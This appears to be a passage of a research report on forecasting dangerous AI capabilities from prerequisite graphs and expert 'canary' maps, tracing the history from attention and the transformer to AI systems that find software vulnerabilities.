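A language model can read the text around a citation and judge what the citation is for, but this is difficult. Jurgens and colleagues give the example of a paper that describes ImageNet as a large and widely used image database. That sentence looks like background, and only the sentence before it shows that the paper's own data set builds on ImageNet. Newer language models also make mistakes, and they tend to overcount. Trišović and colleagues found that without corrections, leading models would have overestimated adoption by 22 per cent and customisation by 124 per cent. A graph built this way may therefore contain too many dependencies.

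### Six million contributions

Jansen (2026), in *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, used a language model to extract 6 million contributions from 655,000 papers and connect them with 36 million prerequisite edges. A prerequisite edge is an arrow recording that one contribution was needed for another. A contribution can be a method, a data set, a finding or a new way of posing a problem, so it is about the size of the advances in the invented network that led to an unaided break-in. The work has four steps:

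1. Choose the papers. The program started from about 120,000 papers on language processing, then repeatedly added the open-access papers that the existing ones relied on most often.

2. Extract the contributions. The language model reads the full text of a paper and lists what is new in it, with a description of each item. The average is about nine contributions per paper.

3. List the prerequisites. For each contribution, the model goes back to the text and names what it built on, about six things on average. It explains each one, finds the reference and labels it "core" or "peripheral".

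4. Draw the arrows. The model compares each prerequisite with the contributions of the cited paper and picks the ones that match.

For example, one paper in the graph introduced a way to explain an answer as a tree of reasoning steps. It cites an earlier paper on drawing a conclusion from several premises at once. A citation map would link the two papers as a whole, but this graph links only the earlier paper's reasoning task to the later paper's trees, with an arrow from the first to the second. Each paper cost about $0.10 to process, and the whole graph took about $80,000 of computing, a small sum for a government.

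Jansen checked the steps on small samples. In 25 papers, the model found 91 per cent of the contributions that the system's designer had listed by hand, and an outside expert's check gave 94 per cent. Of 149 prerequisites the model extracted, an expert judged 10 wrong, mostly because the link was weak or ran in the wrong direction. Two stronger language models then reviewed 250 arrows. GPT-5.5 marked 4.4 per cent as wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5 marked 12 per cent.

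If errors are independent, a chain of three arrows has a 68 to 87 per cent chance of being entirely right, far better than the one-in-eight chance for a chain of patent citations. However, the reviewers counted an arrow as right if the later paper's text supported it, and authors may call something a foundation when they could easily have done without it.

### Tracing BERT backwards

A harmless target shows what a backward query returns. Google's language model BERT, unlike earlier models that read in one direction, uses the words on both sides of each word. Jansen published the graph's full record for BERT's design, which lists seven prerequisites:

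| Prerequisite | Label | Where the graph traces it |
|---|---|---|
| The part of the transformer that reads text | Core | The 2017 transformer paper |
| A method for splitting words into pieces | Core | A 2016 paper on Google's translation system |
| The finding that one-directional models miss context | Core | A 2018 paper on ELMo, an earlier language model |
| Training by guessing hidden words | Peripheral | The BERT paper itself |
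| Training by judging whether one sentence follows another | Peripheral | The BERT paper itself |
| Very large amounts of text and computing power | Peripheral | The BERT paper itself |
| Techniques that keep training stable | Peripheral | No match |

Someone who knew little about language models could learn from this answer where BERT came from. It also has gaps. The record cites OpenAI's first GPT model as another source for the third item, but the graph did not contain that paper, so the arrow doesn't connect to anything.

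The labels are a bigger problem. Guessing hidden words is labelled "peripheral", although according to the same record BERT would not learn to combine the words on both sides without this training. A forecaster who kept only the "core" prerequisites would drop both this training and the computing power. BERT's method of splitting words is labelled "core", although a different method would probably have worked nearly as well. In Jansen's check, an expert judged about 29 per cent of the "peripheral" prerequisites to be core.

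Tracing prerequisites further back quickly produces too many to read. Each contribution has about six, which gives about 37 two steps back and 227 three steps back, though some will be repeats. Tracing forwards produces even more. Retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that lets a language model look up documents before it answers, has 33,038 contributions downstream of it within five steps. A government that asked what this technique might unlock would get a list too long to read.

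The record for BERT also comes from BERT's own paper, so nobody could have looked it up before BERT existed. To get a warning, a forecaster would have to describe an unbuilt target and ask what it would need.

### Choosing prerequisites from a list

Jansen tested whether language models can pick out a contribution's prerequisites from a list. In each of 2,000 problems, the model received a description of a target contribution and a randomly ordered list of 100 others, none newer than the target. Some were the target's prerequisites according to the graph, and the rest had descriptions similar to the target's. The model had to rank the prerequisites first.

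The score is mean average precision (MAP). At each correct item in the ranked list, we calculate the share of items so far that are correct. We average these shares for each problem, then average the results over all problems. If a target has two prerequisites and the model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. If the prerequisites are at positions 2, 4, 6 and so on, the average is 0.5.

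A random order scored 0.12. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.48 on the 205 problems from papers published after its knowledge cutoff in August 2025. It had not seen those papers in training, so this is a fair backtest of whether it can work out what new research needs. It scored 0.53 on older papers, which suggests that memory helps only a little.

Models have improved quickly. GPT-4o mini, about two years older than Opus 4.6, scored 0.14 on papers after its own cutoff, and models newer than Opus 4.6 would probably do better. The good models also seem to rely on more than similar wording. A program that ranked the candidates only by how closely their descriptions resembled the target's scored 0.09, below chance, probably because the wrong answers had been chosen for that resemblance.

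### Naming prerequisites without a list

*SCIPATHS* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Five machine-learning researchers studied contributions from papers at four leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. For each contribution, they listed the advances without which nobody could have achieved it "in its claimed form". Each entry should name a function, such as a visual encoder whose output matches the meaning of text, rather than a detail such as training for three epochs. The researchers made 262 lists, each of which took 45 to 60 minutes.

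The language models received only a short description of each target and had to write the list of prerequisites from it. On 212 test targets, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggested about five prerequisites per target. About 16 per cent of its suggestions matched an expert's item, and it found about 25 per cent of the experts' items. Its F1 score, which combines these two shares, was 0.189. GPT-5 Mini suggested more than nine prerequisites per target but found only 16 per cent of the experts' items.

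The models were worst at identifying core methods, which are what a forecaster most needs to know. Gemini found only 12 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent of the existing AI models that a target had used as a starting point and 34 per cent of the data sources. In a typical failure, a model might suggest "asynchronous reinforcement learning", a broad kind of training, and miss the specific technique for handling out-of-date training data that made the target work. The broad answer would be of little use to a funder, because thousands of researchers work on reinforcement learning.

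The low score is partly due to strict marking. Another language model decided whether a suggestion matched an expert's item, and in a check on 60 pairs it accepted only about 61 per cent of the matches that people accepted. With a more lenient judge, which accepted too many matches, the top scores rose to about 0.33. The true figure is probably between the strict and lenient scores.

Experts don't fully agree on these lists either. In a pilot on eight papers, pairs of experts agreed on an average of 74 per cent of the items that at least one of them had listed. This is equivalent to an F1 score of roughly 0.85, but the experts had read the papers, and Chamoun and colleagues did not test how well they would do from the description alone. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made lists with access to the paper, worked examples and several attempts to choose from, it scored about 0.60 on a separate set of targets.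 Much of the model's difficulty therefore seems to come from not having the finished paper.

The 0.48 in the ranking test and the 0.189 here are on different scales, so the gap between them means little in itself. The important difference is that the ranking test always included the answers among the 100 candidates it gave the models. To explain the unaided break-in, a model would only need to pick "whole-project reader" and "command-running agent" from the list, whereas in SciPaths it would have to generate both itself.

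A forecaster can search the literature but has no guarantee that the results will contain the answer. Chamoun and colleagues also tested this kind of search. When Gemini searched for earlier papers using only the description of the target, its results contained a suitable paper for just 12 per cent of the advances that had one. Searching with its own list of prerequisites did no better, but searching with the experts' list raised the figure to 40 per cent. Ranking cannot recover an advance that the search missed, so the 0.48 probably overstates how well a complete system would work.

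The "unmapped" label in SciPaths would be especially useful for forecasting. The experts gave it to any prerequisite that no single earlier study supplied. For a capability that doesn't exist yet, an unmapped prerequisite could be the missing advance that a government should watch for. It could also be something too general to credit to a single paper, so a person would have to tell these cases apart.

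### Reconstructing the history of AI methods

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Atlas*, built a graph of AI methods from 1.03 million papers published between 1965 and 2025. It has 9.4 million arrows of seven types:

| Type | What the later work does with the earlier method | Part of a method's lineage? |
|---|---|---|
| Extends | Adds a new ability or component | Yes |
| Improves | Makes a part better without changing the core | Yes |
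| Replaces | Swaps an essential part for one that works differently | Yes |
| Adapts | Moves it to a new field or task | Yes |
| Uses component | Borrows it as a supporting part | No |
| Compares | Measures itself against it | No |
| Background | Mentions it for context | No |

A language model reads the text near each reference and chooses the type of arrow. For every arrow except background ones, it also copies the sentences that describe the problem with the earlier method, how the later work solves it, and the solution's drawbacks. A simple program then deletes any arrow whose quotations don't appear in the paper or whose dates are in the wrong order. This prevents invented evidence, but a genuine quotation can still have the wrong label.

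The model that built the graph chose the right type 70.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a stronger model that Wu and colleagues used for checking. Confusing "extends" with "improves" does little harm, because both are part of a lineage, but confusing either with "background" adds or removes a dependency. The model was also instructed to avoid "background" in borderline cases, which makes false dependencies more likely, although later checks remove some of them.

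To test the graph, Wu and colleagues took 133 histories of AI methods from 30 influential survey articles. Their search program starts from one method in a history and explores many routes through the graph, concentrating on promising ones and favouring steps of one to three years. It recovered 84.8 per cent of the methods and 79.0 per cent of the steps between them. A simpler search that kept the ten best routes at each stage recovered 44.9 per cent of the methods and 23.2 per cent of the steps.

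For example, the researchers started a search from ConvNeXt V2, a program for analysing images. The expert history lists VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and ConvNeXt before it. The search found all four in the right order. It also added Caffe, a software tool relevant to implementing VGG, at the beginning and a later paper that used ConvNeXt V2 at the end. These two measures do not penalise such additions.

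This is a good result for reconstruction, but the test involves no forecasting. Every method and arrow was already in the graph, and experts had already chosen which histories to tell.

The search can also miss sources of a dangerous capability because it ignores "uses component" arrows, on the grounds that borrowing a part is different from developing a method further. In the invented network, the unaided break-in came from combining a whole-project reader with a command-running agent. If the reader had been used as a supporting part, the search would have missed that entire branch, including the long-input method. A government would do better to include these arrows and accept a longer list.

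Intern-Atlas also lists known problems that no method has solved well. This list could be a sensible place to look for the next advance, though it might help someone who wants to build a dangerous system. Wu and colleagues had a language model propose research ideas from the list. In blind comparisons, AI researchers preferred these ideas to those from a model without the graph 88 per cent of the time. Their preferences don't show that the ideas would work or that anyone would carry them out.

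### What the graphs leave out

All three projects draw mainly on research that succeeded. Chamoun and colleagues chose targets that later papers had used or extended, and the Intern-Atlas histories come from surveys of influential methods. This is reasonable for studying how past successes came about, but it can mislead someone trying to forecast future ones.

Suppose that 40 teams combine a whole-project reader with a command-running agent, and two of them, or 5 per cent, produce a system that can break into computers. If only those two teams publish, the combination will look reliable in the graph, because every successful system has both parts. To estimate the chance that new research will lead to a capability, a forecaster would need to know about failures like the other 38, which are mostly missing from the literature.

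Substitutes are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to delay a capability. The question in SciPaths is whether a target would have been possible in its claimed form, but a government cares whether anyone could have reached the same ability in some other form. If a capability has several requirements, and each requirement can be met in several ways, the year in which everything is ready is

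ready = max over requirements (min over substitutes (year of arrival))

In the invented network, the whole-project reader arrived in year 3 and the command-running agent in year 4, which completed the prerequisites. The break-in followed two years later. Suppose a government had stopped the long-input method, and a search tool had made a whole-project reader possible in year 5 instead. The prerequisites would then have been complete in year 5, a delay of one year. If the search tool had worked by year 4, stopping the long-input method would have caused no delay. The prerequisite graph would look the same in both cases, because it contains only the methods that people used.

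The projects offer partial remedies. SciPaths separates what a target needed from the papers that could supply it, and allows more than one paper for each need. But it records only one way of breaking a target into needs, while acknowledging that several may be valid. Intern-Atlas uses "replaces" arrows to show where one method has taken over from another, which is evidence of substitutes, but only of those already found. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a graph in which several premises lead together to one conclusion. This can show that a result depends on both A and B, but a government would also need to know when either one is enough.

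None of these graphs has a separate node type for dangerous capabilities. The closest equivalent is a test result. A model's performance on a particular task counts as a contribution under Jansen's instructions, so a paper reporting that an AI agent broke into test computers could appear in the graph. Someone would still have to recognise the result as dangerous and decide what level of performance matters. A skill that emerges from general training, as with Claude Mythos Preview, may never appear as a paper's contribution.

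The released graph also includes only open-access papers. Jansen considers this a minor limitation for AI, but a forecaster worried about biological weapons would need the biology literature, much of which is behind paywalls. For AI systems, some of the missing information is in code repositories and the developers' own descriptions. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) tests whether programs can trace a language model's dependencies from these sources and from papers. It separates direct dependencies, which go into training, from indirect ones, which influence decisions about methods or testing. Such tracing could extend a graph to systems that have no full research paper, but not to details that a company keeps secret.

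### A proper backtest for danger

The existing tests show that language models can often recognise the prerequisites of ordinary research. A test for dangerous capabilities would need at least five further steps:

1. Fix the list of capabilities first. The nine that Shevlane and colleagues named in 2023 would be a start. Each needs a threshold, such as breaking into half of a fixed set of test networks without help. Capabilities that never arrive stay on the list, so that false alarms count.

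2. Hide the future. The papers, the graph and the language model's training data must all stop at the same date. Otherwise the model may simply remember what happened.

3. Ask for a short forecast with dates. For each capability, the method names at most ten advances, including any that don't exist yet, along with known substitutes. It also gives the probability that the capability will arrive by certain dates, which the testers can score with log-loss.

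4. Judge necessity separately. Experts who have not seen the forecasts decide afterwards which advances were enabling. Where they can afford it, engineers rebuild the system without the advance and see whether it still passes the threshold.

5. Compare the graph with cheaper methods. These should include a list of the most cited recent papers, a language model without the graph, and experts working from their own knowledge.

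Suppose the method names 90 advances for the nine capabilities, and 18 turn out to be enabling. If 15 of the 90 most cited papers were also enabling, the graph would have added very little, because a funder could have studied those papers instead and found almost as many enabling advances.

The hardest step in practice is keeping the model from knowing what happened later. A backtest with Claude Opus 4.6 can cover only events since August 2025, and those 16 months or so are too short to show a lead time of several years. GPT-4o mini's training data end in October 2023, which allows about three years, but the model barely beat chance at recognising prerequisites. Researchers could train a strong model on old text alone, but that would be expensive. They could also publish forecasts from today's best models and wait, which costs little and rules out hindsight but gives no answer for years.

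Nine capabilities are also too few to measure the method's success rate precisely. If all nine arrived and the method identified an enabling advance for six, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. Adding a few hundred harmless capabilities would narrow this range, provided that they depend on earlier research in much the same way as dangerous ones. This assumption is fair for computer break-ins, which draw on the same coding skills as ordinary software work, but less safe for biological weapons, where success may also depend on laboratory skills that no paper describes.

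## Expert maps of which AI milestones depend on which

A prerequisite graph built from papers contains only steps that somebody has already taken, but experts can also name steps that are still missing. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2020) used expert interviews to list what AI could not yet do, then mapped which of those abilities might depend on which. They call an ability a canary if many others depend on it, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A second paper, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), develops the method further.

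### The method

1. List the milestones. The researchers choose a future event and ask experts from several disciplines what stands in its way. Each expert answers only from their own experience. For example, a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of methods they use every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone.

2. Draw the arrows. The experts discuss which milestones would help with which others and draw a shared map. If they can't agree, they vote.

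3. Pick out the canaries. A canary can be a milestone with many arrows to others that the event requires. It can also be a bottleneck, meaning the only way to reach something important.

An arrow in these maps does not always mean that one milestone is a prerequisite for another. In the 2020 version, it means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on the other more likely. The 2021 version lets experts specify that an arrow means "necessary" but does not require them to. A canary is therefore not always an enabling advance. It is also an ability rather than a piece of research, so a funder who knows which canary to watch still has to find the research that might produce it.

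The invented network that ended in an unaided break-in shows how the two kinds of canary differ. The long-input method has the most outgoing arrows, with two, but one leads to the contract reader, which has nothing to do with break-ins. Each of the five upstream advances has just one arrow leading towards the break-in, so counting those arrows doesn't narrow the list. Looking for bottlenecks doesn't narrow it either unless the experts consider substitutes, because the network shows all five advances as necessary. If the experts knew that a search tool could replace the long-input method, they could cross that method off and concentrate on the others.

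### Canaries for human-level AI

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. In 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or other areas of AI, and the rest came from philosophy, psychology, animal cognition, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. Cremer asked what they thought deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) could never do, and which limitations other people failed to notice.

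The interviews produced a list of 34 milestones, from grammar and common sense to causal reasoning and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows themselves, without the group of experts that their method calls for. In 2020 they found two canaries:

- Symbol-like representations: the ability to break an input into separate, abstract parts and attach symbols to them. This includes variable binding, such as keeping track of the fact that *x* stands for 7. The researchers thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory might all rest on it.
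- Flexible memory: the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new tasks.

The 2021 version adds a third, positing unobservables, which means using concepts that can't be seen in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

The researchers explained their arrows in detail only for flexible memory:

| Ability said to depend on flexible memory | Why |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old data | The system has to retrieve and change what it stored earlier |
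| Learning from changing data | It has to correct its records as new data arrive |
| Continual learning | It has to do the same over a long period |
| Coping with "brittle" environments, where rewards are unclear or come late | It has to remember which actions led to which rewards |
| Reasoning by analogy | It has to compare a new case with stored ones |

Arrow counts depend partly on how people divide up the milestones. For example, learning from changing data and continual learning are nearly the same ability. If the researchers had merged them, flexible memory would have had four arrows in this table instead of five.

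### Working back from a harm

The other example in *Artificial Canaries* starts from a harm, the use of AI to manipulate voters. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest first interviewing people who run online political campaigns, because these people know what currently limits their influence. The campaigners might report that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology, child language and evolution would then map the steps towards a more convincing bot. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis, which judges the feelings expressed in a text, as a possible canary.

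This example is hypothetical. The researchers did not do the interviews or draw the map. But asking the people who might cause a harm what is stopping them is a good idea, because the answer may never appear in a research paper. A government worried about break-ins could ask professional security testers the same question.

The example also shows that a warning might give little time. In 2020, several months before the paper appeared, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text. GPT-3 learned to write by predicting text in general, so a regulator watching for progress in sentiment analysis could easily have missed it.

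### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Cremer and Whittlestone call their map preliminary and one of many possible. They note that an earlier survey found experts were willing to accept many different relationships between AI milestones. A larger and more varied group might produce a better map but would find it harder to agree on one. Machine-learning researchers may also overrate the areas they work on, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do.

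The arrows have no dates, so the map does not show how much warning a canary would give. The researchers accept that some canaries could lead to further advances very quickly. They considered giving each arrow a strength but decided against it because the milestones were too abstract for such figures to mean much.

The method also requires someone to choose the event beforehand and doesn't help them choose it. Publishing a map could speed up the event by showing researchers what to work on. Cremer and Whittlestone think the benefits are likely to outweigh this risk, and they would rather watch a few unimportant milestones than miss an important one.

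### How the map compares with events up to December 2026

If the map is right, flexible memory and symbol-like representations should generally have arrived before the abilities that rest on them. Five of those abilities can be compared with what has happened since:

| Ability | Supposed prerequisite | Reached by December 2026? | Did the prerequisite come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Symbol-like representations | Yes | Unknown |
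| Mathematical reasoning | Symbol-like representations | Yes | Unknown |
| Learning how to learn | Flexible memory | Partly, from 2020 | Probably not |
| Coping with brittle environments | Flexible memory | Partly | Probably not |
| Continual learning | Flexible memory | Partly | Unclear, since both are incomplete |

Language models now routinely write grammatical text, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. But no separate breakthrough in symbol-like representations preceded these abilities. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, help explain why. They trained a transformer on short programs in which variables could refer to other variables, in chains of up to four steps. The model had no built-in way of binding variables. At first it guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut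 that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chains correctly.

An ability like this can therefore develop in a model during ordinary training, and people may discover it only when they look for it. Perhaps large language models learned to bind variables before they mastered grammar, as the map would suggest, but nobody was measuring this at the time. Results from one small model trained on artificial programs can't settle the question. A canary is of little use to a forecaster if researchers detect it years after the abilities it was supposed to predict.

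The evidence on learning how to learn is less favourable to the map. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), research published in 2020 showed that language models could adapt to many new tasks from a few examples in their input, without any change to the model itself. These models kept nothing between conversations, so they had a basic form of learning how to learn without lasting memory. Defenders of the map could reply that the input serves as a flexible memory, because the model can store and retrieve information there. The definition of flexible memory is loose enough to allow this, which also makes the arrow very hard to disprove.

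Flexible memory remains incomplete. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems improve with experience in six areas, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. A system that remembers what the labels mean needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

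To separate learning from general ability, the researchers compared each system's average score with experience and its score when it started every problem afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best gain across the six areas was 25.4 per cent, so systems learn from experience but miss most of the possible improvement. They often stuck to early mistakes even when feedback showed they were wrong, which suggests reinterpreting old data is still difficult too.

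The best system kept its whole history in the input of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no special memory. The same model scored 18.2 per cent when it kept notes instead, and one purpose-built memory system gained only 8.6 per cent at the highest cost of any system tested. Longer inputs seem to have partly replaced the memory that the experts thought was missing. A funder who followed only research on memory systems would have overlooked this substitute.

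*Continual Learning Exam* reports similar results for continual learning. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments from the same job, and a system must pass each assignment to reach the next. The models do not change, but the software around them can save notes and procedures. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 28 tasks. A system may fail simply because an assignment is hard, so these figures don't measure learning alone. More capable models have appeared since both tests, so the scores may be out of date.

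Another approach is to keep training the model itself, but new training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still affects large language models.

The experts seem to have identified a lasting gap. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) still described large models as fundamentally limited in continuous operation six years after the interviews, although the models surpass people in several areas. A forecast that a problem will remain hard can help a funder see that there may still be time to prepare.

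But dangerous capabilities emerged before the gap closed. Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at finding security flaws while tests still showed that AI systems learned poorly from experience. AI systems can also carry out long series of steps on a computer, which is at least part of coping with brittle environments, although software often gives quicker feedback than the experts had in mind. A government that had treated flexible memory as a general alarm would have had no warning of Mythos. Cremer and Whittlestone, though, chose their canaries to warn of HLMI, which may still require better memory, so a government worried about computer break-ins would need a separate map.

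The map also omits the use of existing methods with more data and computing power, which produced much of this progress. Some of Cremer's interviewees expected new abilities to emerge this way, while others thought that new ideas were essential, so in this case their disagreement was a better clue than the map. The map lists what deep learning could not do, which leaves little room for the first view. More computing power is not among its 34 milestones, and the closest one, "scalability", is the ability to learn new features without needing disproportionately more computing power.

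### Connecting AI techniques to dangers

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Whittlestone, used expert judgement to connect approaches to AI with the safety problems each might cause. One such problem is interruptibility, whether people can stop a system while it is running, which researchers often study in systems that learn by trial and error. The team distinguished artefacts, the kinds of systems people build, from techniques, the methods used to build them. They used research papers and media documents to see which artefacts and techniques safety researchers had studied.

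"AI Paradigms and AI Safety: Mapping Artefacts and Techniques to Safety Issues" found that safety research concentrated heavily on certain approaches and did not look far enough ahead. Its map links AI research to safety problems, which the canaries map for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does not do, but it does not show which advance leads to the next. A forecaster could combine the two by listing the possible safety problems for each milestone in the canaries map.

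Continual learning is an example of why this would help. Its place in the canaries map doesn't indicate any danger, but *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* points out that some safety research assumes a model stops changing after training. If a model kept learning after release, safety tests run before release might no longer describe it. Before anyone had built a good continual learner, a funder who saw this connection could pay for the development of ways to retest such models.

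### What experts add, and what they lack

Experts can start from a purpose, such as manipulating voters, and work back to what is missing. They can also judge whether an ability would be dangerous and suggest untried substitutes. Citation maps contain none of this information, and the language models in SciPaths missed most of the prerequisites experts had named.

However, expert maps are hard to enlarge. With 34 milestones there are 34 × 33 = 1,122 possible arrows, which would take one expert about 19 hours to consider at a minute each. With 340 milestones, it would take more than 1,900 hours, about a working year. Jansen's graph has 6 million contributions. A practical compromise might be to have a language model propose a few hundred arrows for experts to judge, although the experts would also need time to add steps the model had missed.

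Expert maps are also hard to reproduce. The same 25 interviews led to two canaries in 2020 and three in 2021, and another pair of researchers might have chosen different ones. Several groups could independently draw maps from the same list to test how much the choice depends on who makes it. If four out of five groups picked flexible memory, a funder could take it more seriously than if only one did.

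The method's most serious weakness is its lack of a track record. Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that only trials could show how accurate it is, but the reprint of their paper in a book (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) added no trial results. A fair trial would need measurable milestones so that the experts' answers could be scored. For instance, experts could define flexible memory as a gain of at least 80 per cent on *Continual Learning Bench*, then estimate when systems will reach it and which abilities will follow within two years.

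## The transformer: what was visible in 2017

One way to test early warning is to trace an existing capability back to the advances behind it and ask how early anyone could have identified them. The transformer suits this test well. Google researchers published it in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and less than nine years later a language model could find security flaws in every major operating system. But the result of such a test depends heavily on how researchers conduct it, as two American studies from the 1960s show.

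### Two look-backs with opposite answers

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense studied how much its new weapons depended on research. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Teams of specialists identified what was technically new in each system and traced it back to "events", each a new idea and the first work to test it. They found 710 events, all since 1945, and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many. About 61 per cent of the events came from work meant to meet the needs of a specific system.

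Sherwin and Isenson (1967), in an earlier summary also called *Project Hindsight*, attributed the better performance of the new weapons to the combined effect of many innovations. Only 10 per cent of these innovations existed when engineers designed the previous generation of weapons. Undirected science, meaning research outside any programme with a practical mission, produced 0.3 per cent of the events, or about two of the 710. They added that such science might still prove valuable over 50 years or more.

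NSF, which funds much of America's basic research, responded with a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). It covered civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, and followed some events back to the 1850s. The researchers traced magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computer memories, to work on crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70 per cent of the events they found were "non-mission" research, which scientists did to understand something rather than to build something.

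The two studies covered very different periods. In *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, a review of ways to judge research, Kostoff (1995) notes that mission-oriented work peaks about 10 years before an innovation and non-mission work about 30 years before. A 20-year look-back therefore includes only the mission-oriented peak.

The figures in TRACES allow an estimate of how much this matters. Twenty years before the innovations appeared, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and the other 30 had the same timing as the mission-oriented ones. Counting only the last 20 years would leave 21 non-mission events and about 19 others, so the non-mission share would fall from 70 to about 53 per cent.

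This is a large change, but it can't explain a figure as low as 0.3 per cent. Hindsight studied improved versions of existing weapons, while TRACES studied new kinds of product, which probably depend more on recent science. The two studies also defined basic research differently, and each favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for.

Some of Hindsight's other findings matter more for early warning. The teams worked backwards from finished weapons because people who contribute knowledge rarely know many of its eventual uses. Much of the research also happened after development had started. For the Minuteman II missile, this was true of 60 per cent of the research events, so a complete map of existing research on the first day of development would have missed most of what the missile needed. Developers of at least three other systems began work after being wrongly assured that all the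 necessary knowledge existed.

### Tracing AI-found software flaws back to 2014

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), that was a fraction of what the new model found, and earlier models could not write the code to exploit the flaws they found.

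The ability has since become cheaper and easier to use. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which an automated system confirmed and repaired 948 flaws in the Linux operating system for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) recounts how, in November 2026, a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use.

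If we take April 2026 as the endpoint, one line of descent is fairly clear:

| Advance | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | A translation program can look back at the most relevant words in the original sentence |
| Transformer | June 2017 | A network built mainly from attention can process all the words of a training text at once |
| Large-scale pretraining | 2018 to 2020 | A model learns general skills by predicting words in huge amounts of text |
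| Coding models | July 2021 | A model that has also learned from public code writes working programs |
| Reinforcement learning on code and other tasks | Mainly from 2024 | A model practises, and training rewards the attempts that work |

Before attention, neural translation programs compressed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and lost detail when the sentence was long. Attention gives each word in the source sentence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To translate "bank" in "the bank of the river", a program might put a weight of 0.6 on "bank" and 0.3 on "river", so it can choose the word for a riverbank rather than a financial bank. The transformer uses the same operation among the words of a single text. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward.

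Which work gets credit also depends on how far back we look. A five-year look-back from April 2026 would include AI companies' work on coding and reinforcement learning. Ten years would add the transformer, 12 years attention, and 30 years the LSTM, which dates from 1997.

The transformer also led to chatbots, image generators and much else, and we follow this branch only because we know where it ended.

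### What a forecaster could have known at each date

When Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio released their paper on attention in September 2014, it had no citations, so a citation map could not show its importance. Several rival methods looked at least as promising. Google researchers reported strong translation results without attention that same month, and within weeks other teams released networks that could read from and write to a separate memory. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio hoped to improve the translation of rare words next, and they did not suggest any use in computer security.

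By June 2017 researchers were heavily citing work on attention, and an early-warning system such as DELPHI might well have flagged it. The transformer paper was new and had no citations. It reported a gain of more than two points over the best earlier systems on a standard measure of English-to-German translation. But only a month before, Facebook had released a fast translation system that used convolutional networks, which were best known from image recognition. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself, and received far more public attention than the transformer.

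In 2017, someone tracing the research behind automated hacking would have found an obvious line of work to watch, and it had almost nothing to do with translation. In August 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held a contest in which seven computer systems found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help. The systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

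In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of about eight years until AI could write short pieces of code, such as a sorting routine. But "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, listed images, audio and video as planned applications and did not mention code generation.

In 2018 pretraining seemed to be the important advance, and it was not clear that it needed the transformer. ELMo and ULMFiT, two influential pretrained models from early that year, both used LSTMs. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT came later, used transformers and did better on many language tests. By then citations to the transformer were rising quickly, so a forecaster could have seen that it mattered for language processing. When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in February 2019, it cited worries about misleading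 news stories, impersonation and spam.

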